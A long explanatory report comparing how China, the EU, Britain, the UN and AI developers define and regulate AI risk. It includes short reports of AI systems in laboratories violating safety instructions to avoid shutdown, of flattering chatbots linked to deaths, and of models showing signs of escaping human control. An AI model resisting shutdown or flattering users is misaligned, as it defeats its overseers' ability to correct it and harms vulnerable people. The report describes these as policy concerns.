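Framework 3.0 is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. But Wen called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it. He added that following it may win customers' trust.

The binding rules are mainly in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of 2023. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, explained in The Indian Express that a company's obligations depend mainly on whether it offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must police content, protect users and label what the AI generates. Officials can also inspect the training data and algorithms. China does not require an independent evaluator inside a laboratory while a model is in training, a measure that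 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed in the United States.

Because these duties depend on providing a service to the public, a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in-house would largely escape them. California's law, by contrast, applies to developers based on the size of the training run. Zhao pointed out that releasing a model for others to download may not clearly count as providing a service either. This omission is awkward because Chinese companies favour this kind of release.

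Regulators have started to address AI agents separately. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first in the world.

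### The case for governing without slowing down

Sacks presents safety rules as making a country lose ground in a race. Chinese officials usually deny this trade-off. Their formula gives development and *anquan* equal weight, and the argument for it is that each supports the other. A country that fails to develop its own AI is insecure because it depends on foreigners who can cut it off. Accidents and abuse would hinder development, and TC260 writes that timely control of risks supports innovation. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision.

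The second half of the case is that people can govern AI much as they govern other powerful technologies. Chinese policymakers have generally held that technical standards, regulation and state oversight can contain its risks, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, the researcher Li Yangchun said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Li also said that testers should keep updating the tests as the technology changes. TC260 looks to bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization for international cooperation.

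On this view, a general slowdown is unnecessary, and one designed by the leading American companies is suspect. Guo dismissed "fearmongering" in September, and a *China Daily* editorial argued that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei had paired the slowdown with a call to block chip sales to China.

The case is strongest for harms that products already cause, where an inspector can find a fault and order a repair. It is weaker for recursive self-improvement. TC260 has revised its framework once a year, which may be a long time if AI is speeding up its own development. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the regulator, said in the same radio report that China still lacked adequate routine tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.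 Giving the two goals equal weight also helps little when they conflict. If a laboratory had to stop a promising training run to make it safe, someone would have to choose between them, and TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" in its own principles.

### Political security first

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a different list of AI risks in the magazine *China Cybersecurity* just before the framework's release. He put political security first, which in official Chinese usage means above all the security of Communist Party rule. He feared that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread false and harmful messages. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, drawing on *Newsweek*, lists his other five risks as attacks on critical infrastructure, the theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, limits on technology exports, challenges to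 control over society, and the use of AI in war. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to Chinese infrastructure.

As a remedy, Chen called for party control of the internet and data, and for turning the advantages of party leadership into effective governance of AI. He almost certainly meant *anquan* in the sense of security. TC260, by contrast, mostly prescribes tests, audits and emergency plans.

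Tse said that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". This fits the evidence better than the conclusion that experts cited by Vesti.bg drew from the article, that Americans focus on catastrophe for humanity and China on the party's survival. Their contrast is too simple for either country. Chen runs an intelligence service whose job is to protect the regime, so his priorities are good evidence of what his ministry wants but weaker evidence of what the whole government believes. Still, he and the standards committee overlap on export controls, which suggests that their inclusion in Framework 3.0 was deliberate. The American government has also given an intelligence chief the power to decide which models are dangerous.

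### The *Qiushi* essay

Late in 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and says this could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

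It is debatable whether the essay signals a change of policy. Those who think it does can point to the journal's standing and to a clear progression. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", TC260 wrote about recursive self-improvement in September, and the party's journal then discussed human extinction seriously.

Sceptics can answer that an essay doesn't oblige anyone to act. Sheehan himself said in May, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that the leadership had not made up its mind. The newsletter AI Safety in China described an earlier report from a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that highly general AI might escape control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. Both judgements came before the summer's escapes, so they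 may be out of date. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reported that Trump wrote before his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Trump had his own reasons to say so, but the two leaders did not agree to slow anything down.

The evidence favours the sceptics for now, since no binding Chinese rule yet makes an intelligence explosion grounds for halting work on a model. The mandatory standard for agents will be an early test. If it applies to models that a company has built but not yet released to the public, Chinese regulators will have begun to act on the danger that *Qiushi* described.

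## The European Union and Britain: rights, product safety and systemic risk

China's binding rules apply mainly to AI services that companies offer to the public. The European Union (EU) also regulates the most capable models themselves, but its legislators added those rules late to a law that the European Commission had designed for ordinary products. The AI Act of 2024 therefore contains two definitions of danger. In the first, an AI system is a product that may harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, and its use determines how strictly the law treats it. The second, systemic risk, applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models and depends on what they can do.

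### Danger by use

The formal text of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sorts AI systems into tiers:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice on the Act's list of bans | Social scoring, inferring workers' emotions | Nobody may sell or use a system for it |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use on the list in Annex III | Parts of medical devices, software for recruitment or policing | Checks before sale, monitoring afterwards |
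| Transparency | Direct contact with people, or generated content | Chatbots, deepfakes | Companies must tell users and label content |
| Everything else | None of the above | Spam filters | Almost no duties |

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but nobody has to calculate either one to place most systems in a tier. Legislators weighed both when they wrote the lists. A recruitment program that misjudges 1% of applicants is therefore in the same tier as one that misjudges 30%.

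The European Union's *Annex III* includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so software that ranks applicants is high-risk by default. According to *AI Act overview* (2024), a listed system is exempt from the high-risk tier if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, which might include converting every CV to the same format. Ranking software doesn't qualify because it involves profiling, the use of personal data to judge someone's abilities or behaviour, and the exemptions never cover profiling.

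The maker then has to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check that its training data are suitable, write technical documentation, and design the software so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule it. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the software meets the legal requirements. Many medical devices need an independent body's approval, but the maker of recruitment software does the assessment itself. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on European toys and kettles, and registers the software in an EU database. An employer that uses the software must tell applicants.

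A company that follows officially recognised technical standards is presumed to have complied, as Smuha explains, so much depends on what those standards contain. Smuha also notes that public authorities must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. The benefits software in the earlier example is also high-risk, so the welfare agency would have to make that assessment, though most private employers would not.

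### Danger by capability

The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

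The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Compute is only a proxy for capability, so a developer can argue that its large model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a smaller one as dangerous. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than California can impose for a violation. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

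A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must assess the four systemic risks named in the code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists examples that include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. Discrimination by a widely used model could qualify as a risk to fundamental rights, but it is not among the four risks that companies must always assess. Rights are therefore less prominent in the EU's second definition of danger than in its first.

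ALLAI adds that the assessment accompanies each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. The duty can therefore begin before the public sees a model, a stage that Chinese rules largely don't cover. A company decides beforehand how much risk it will accept, measures the model against that level, and adds safeguards until the model passes. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this an improvement on existing practice. Setting the level beforehand makes it harder for a company to relax its standards once a profitable model is ready. But two companies could still accept different chances of the same disaster. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits this difference somewhat, because signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art.

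### The 2026 amendment and the military exclusion

The EU made its first substantive changes to the Act in July 2026, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The official reasons for delaying those rules, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that the technical standards were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

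According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The recruitment software is still high-risk, but its maker does not have to prove anything about it under the Act until December 2027.

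The amendment also narrowed some definitions. A component now has a "safety function" only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Features for convenience or efficiency don't count, even inside a regulated product. The amendment made it easier for companies to investigate bias. A company can't easily tell whether its software marks down disabled applicants unless it knows which applicants are disabled, and European data law restricts the use of such information. The Act already let makers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias, under safeguards. The amendment extended that permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI.

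Legislators also added two prohibitions, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and those that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps. The ban applies to systems that companies build for the purpose, and to systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that it preserved the Act's "architecture". That is broadly right because the tiers survive, but the second part of the ban departs from them by covering systems whose makers never intended the harmful use.

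The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states. An intelligence service may therefore use a technique that the Act forbids the police to use, if national law allows it. The systemic-risk rules are meant to prevent events such as a criminal using a commercial model to build the invented biological weapon, but the Act would not cover a defence ministry's own model for weapons research.

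### Models without a fixed use

Sorting AI by use has practical advantages. An inspector who knows how a system is used can tell who might get hurt and what a mistake would look like. A company can learn its duties before it spends money on development, and European authorities have decades of experience with product law. The approach also protects people from harms that fall below California's threshold of fifty casualties, such as being unfairly rejected for a job.

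Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found this product-law thinking in the wording of European policy. They analysed official texts from the EU, the United States and China, linking terms that appeared within 15 words of each other. In the European texts, "high risk" had the most connections, and "conformity assessment" was the term most closely tied to other well-connected terms. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the European texts and with "robustness" in the American ones. These results are less surprising given that the European sample included the AI Act itself and the American one included Biden's revoked executive order. The analysis also describes how officials write, which may differ from how inspectors will behave.

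The main objection to the tiers is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model can rank applicants, write a birthday poem and explain a virus. Its developer can't list every use in advance, and a new one may appear after millions of people have access. If the danger is in the model's capabilities, as Chin argued, inspecting the products built on it comes too late.

The EU's answer is its second definition, under which developers of the largest models must look for systemic risks whatever their customers do. Makers of other general-purpose models must at least document their models for the companies that build on them. The Omnibus strengthened this approach by giving the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator can examine both a chatbot and the model underneath it. The ban on nudification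 also shows that European legislators can regulate a foreseeable outcome without waiting for a company to declare what its system is for.

This works fairly well for the biological weapon, but less well for everyday uses. A small employer might paste fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. Because this is a high-risk use, the employer can become the chatbot's legal "provider" and take on the duties of a company that makes recruitment software. It would then have to document and test a system whose inner workings it can't see. Many employers won't know the rule exists, and inspectors would have trouble finding them. Nobody can yet measure how serious this problem is, because the relevant duties don't start until December 2027.

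### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the remit of its AI research institute is one of the better guides to how its government defines AI risk. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials, that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute.

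The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

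Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government still treated bias as a problem, but it had moved the work out of the body that tests the most advanced models, and a competition for new ideas is a weak substitute for testing. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* warned that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, though the government had earlier promised that the institute would tackle them.

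The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AI Now, an American research group, argued that advanced models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence can create a threat to national security. Kyle saw the laboratory as a source of expertise on dangerous science. Both could be right, since the partnership might improve the tests and also make military use seem more normal.

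Kyle used "security" broadly. His letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Used this way, the English word is close in meaning to *anquan*. The institute's remit still included loss of control but no longer included discrimination. The United States, with similar priorities, dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute four months later.

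### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, moved loss of control to the centre of British policy. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the danger he had in mind as recursive self-improvement without human direction. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

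1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter that the institute's directors had sent him the day before. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister reads out their conclusion that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about this, but they were more definite about current safety techniques. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view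 that there is "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. That is a good reason to test the techniques before relying on them, though it doesn't show that they will fail.

Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had just forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. An attack on the department's computers could harm benefit claimants, and so could faulty software that refuses their claims. Since 2025 the institute's priorities have included cyberattacks much more clearly than faulty software of this kind. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may have led to more reports, but the rise is probably too large for awareness to explain all of it.

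The word "always" rules out weighing probability against severity, which makes the principle hard to apply. The guardrails don't specify whose wishes an AI system should follow when its developer, its user and a government disagree, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. They also depend on companies' cooperation. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI for safety work. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, but so far he has only asked companies to be open.

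Burnham also needs American support, because the United States belongs to the G20 and is home to most of the leading developers. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* cites a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. It also puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Burnham has asked his institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, when Britain takes over the presidency.

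## The United Nations and states without leading AI developers

Burnham's guardrails depend on what leading developers tell their governments, but most countries have no leading developer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts, estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and those in all other countries 13.

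For a government in that last group, the largest AI risks may be ones that American and European definitions mostly leave out. Its people may miss the benefits of AI, and its diplomats may have no say in the rules (exclusion). Its hospitals and ministries may rely on foreign systems that others can change or withdraw (dependence). Systems built and tested for other people may harm its citizens (imported harm).

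### Bearing a risk without controlling it

Imported harm is the easiest of these to see. The UN panel cites research in which Tigrinya machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides." Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. The Tigrinya examples show how serious an error can be, but not how often such errors harm patients. The panel found that evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, so the lack of a casualty count from Eritrea is only weak evidence that such harm is rare.

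A person injured by an AI system built abroad may be unable to sue its developer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is also liable. Sacks relied on product-liability claims to restrain developers, but such claims are a much weaker restraint when the victims live on another continent.

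Dependence on foreign AI models matters most when the supplier or its government decides to withhold access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of policy experts in July. Participants reported that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance about access to American models because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Countries outside this group of American partners that have no models of their own have even less to bargain with.

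Suppose a foreign medical chatbot gives bad advice in the minor languages of sixty countries, and five people die of it each year in each country. Those 300 deaths a year would fall outside California's catastrophe rules because they happen one at a time. Each of the sixty governments faces a risk whose probability the developer largely determines. A government could ban the chatbot, but its people would then lose the good advice too. That loss can be serious. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and save thousands from blindness.

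This argument can hold even if catastrophe is likely. The panel judged developing countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to limit the damage. If someone released the invented biological weapon, a country with few hospitals would probably suffer more than most, despite having had no influence over the model that helped make the weapon. A definition of AI risk limited to catastrophe would cover this case but not the case of the chatbot.

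Exclusion stretches the word "risk" because never receiving a benefit is hard to describe as a harm. It therefore fits ISO's definition, which refers to objectives, better than the EU's, which refers to harm. Dependence is better understood as a condition that makes other harms more likely or harder to repair.

The remedies can also conflict. A cheap subscription to a foreign model reduces exclusion but deepens dependence. Models that anyone can download reduce both, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't revoke access, but users can remove the safeguards. People who mainly fear exclusion will want more people to have the most capable models, which people who mainly fear catastrophe will oppose. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, sees American proposals for global AI rules as an attempt to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. He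 offers no proof of that motive, but rules that restricted the best models would put latecomers at a disadvantage whatever the intent.

### Four summits

The wording of the international AI summits has moved from catastrophe towards access:

| Summit | Main wording on danger | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | No government that attended |
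| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models, alongside goals of innovation and inclusivity | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Digital divides and concentrated markets, with safety as one of several qualities of good AI | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects", not described further | None of the leading AI powers |

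Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They mentioned bias and privacy but focused on frontier models, especially their possible uses in cyberattacks and biotechnology. Ministers in Seoul still described AI assistance with chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk.

The Paris summit's statement had 61 signatories, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute.

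The signatories of the Paris text put access to AI first among their priorities, which makes the text closer to what followed in New Delhi than to the two earlier summits. The Week nonetheless groups Paris with those summits as meetings that emphasised frontier risks.

India's summit was the first of the series in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) never uses the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", but uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments recognise the importance of making AI affordable so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" it, and "take note" of a charter on spreading access to computing and other basic resources. On danger, they agree that it remains important to understand AI's security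 aspects better, and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures".

The United States and Britain both signed this time, along with China, Russia and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. Signing was easy for them because the text is not binding, and its emphasis on adoption suits the Trump administration. Such wide agreement meant leaving out most of the developing countries' own case. The declaration presents exclusion as a shortage of resources, hints at dependence in phrases about national sovereignty, and omits mistranslated prescriptions.

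### What the UN panel may assess

The UN's scientific panel has a much wider view of risk and somewhat narrow powers. In the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (26 August 2025), member states asked the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They did not ask it to test models. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

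The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can state that a safeguard fails but can't tell governments to require a better one. This distinction is hard to keep in practice. The first report, for example, says that a global AI fund proposed by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, "may help".

Member states also barred the panel from military AI, and tightened the exclusion as they negotiated. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, an earlier agreement on technology. In the next draft, negotiators wrote that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, the text limited the panel's activities to the non-military domain, and the Assembly kept this wording.

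The panel has applied the limit to biology. It can study how AI might help a private group make the invented weapon, but it treats military uses of the same science as outside its mandate. A single model could serve both, so the panel may assess what the model can do but only some of the people who might use it. Guidance on military users comes from separate talks. The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* excludes civilian AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that many conversations on AI and international security were still exploratory.

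The Assembly adopted the panel's mandate by consensus, but the United States opposed the appointment of its members. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with Paraguay also voting against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members, and warned against ceding authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Her first objection is weak because the panel has no power to dictate anything. Her worry about influence is more reasonable, because a body that decides which research matters can shape what governments later regard as a risk. The limit of two members per country gives some protection against such influence, and the panel has two American and two Chinese members.

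In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel described very different dangers without ranking them. It recorded that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental-health incidents, including deaths. It found that most member states depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". Like the separate International AI Safety Report, it also warned of possible catastrophic outcomes. The panel acknowledged large gaps in knowledge, including how much AI raises the chance that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

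### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented the report on 6 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva that the same resolution had created. The Dialogue is a place for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to talk, and it can't make binding rules. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries.

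Attendance mattered because many of these governments had been absent from earlier discussions. A United Nations advisory body had examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. A government can't object to a definition in discussions it doesn't attend, though attending doesn't guarantee influence.

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. "Capacity" here means the computers, data, skilled people and institutions that a country needs to build, test and regulate AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, described capacity-building as key and called for financing and "measurable progress" in its statement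 to the Dialogue (South Centre, 2026).

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of emerging agreement found by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The first is that AI's promise depends on weighing its risks and on building capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The third is that human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four areas includes a ban. Civil-society groups had asked for red lines, including bans on social scoring and on AI that increases the threat from weapons of mass destruction, as CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes.

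The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. Guterres had argued at the report's launch that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have (United Nations, 2026). The Trump administration, by contrast, fears that shared rules would make the United States lose its lead.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, China gathered governments in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed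 by the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, officially summarises the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but does not define risk or list any dangers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

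These aims imply that the organisation considers unequal access a central risk, along with unsafe and unfair systems. Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" when he proposed the organisation in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South.

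China has an obvious interest in this definition, because a country that leaves American suppliers may well turn to Chinese ones. That country would then depend on China instead, though less so if it downloaded the models and ran them on its own computers. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Their remark that few Africans had joined is hard to reconcile with the ten African founders, about a third of the total. Their criticism about commitments is stronger, because the published aims don't specify how much computing power or training a member will receive.

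WAICO does not have to replace the UN's work. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. In September, China's foreign ministry said the UN should play the main role in governing AI, according to the Indian news agency PTI.

### Too many risks to regulate?

A regulator with ten inspectors can't act on everything in the panel's report, and critics can argue that such a broad definition doesn't help the regulator choose between a mistranslated prescription, a deepfake and a model that resists shutdown. California's threshold of fifty casualties may be arbitrary, but officials can use it to decide which cases to open first. A very broad definition also lets a government present a project it already wanted, such as a new data centre, as protection against AI risk.

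Defenders can reply that deciding what counts as a risk is separate from deciding what to do first. The EU's AI Act covers both recruitment software and the most capable models, with different duties for each. With a broad list of risks, Eritrea's health ministry could start with translation while Britain's institute starts with cyberattacks. If the list were limited to catastrophe, Eritrea wouldn't have that choice. Defenders can add that governments did set a priority in the Geneva consultations. A country without people who can test an AI system can't manage any of its risks, so there is a good case for hiring and training them first.

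That answer works well for a national regulator choosing among local problems, but less well for a shared international fund, because money spent on language data can't also pay for testing models for biological dangers. Governments can also easily agree to prioritize capacity-building, since it doesn't require any developer to stop or change anything.

Member states put off negotiating "priority areas" for international AI governance. The 2025 resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold those negotiations between governments. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the co-chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and sets the meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

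## AI companies and researchers

Leading AI developers chose their own risk priorities years ago, while governments have yet to negotiate shared ones. Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. GovAI adds that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The companies therefore helped shape the definitions of AI risk that now bind them.

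### From a capability to a response

A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, describes a level at which each becomes serious, and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how a danger gets onto the list. It has to meet five criteria:

1. A plausible path leads from the capability to severe harm.
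2. Testers can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm strikes at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI lists three capabilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Each has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a person. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.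 OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards.

The invented biological weapon from the earlier example meets all five criteria. The benefits software fails at least three, because it does not kill thousands, agencies wrongly refused claims long before 2021, and officials can repay the claimants.

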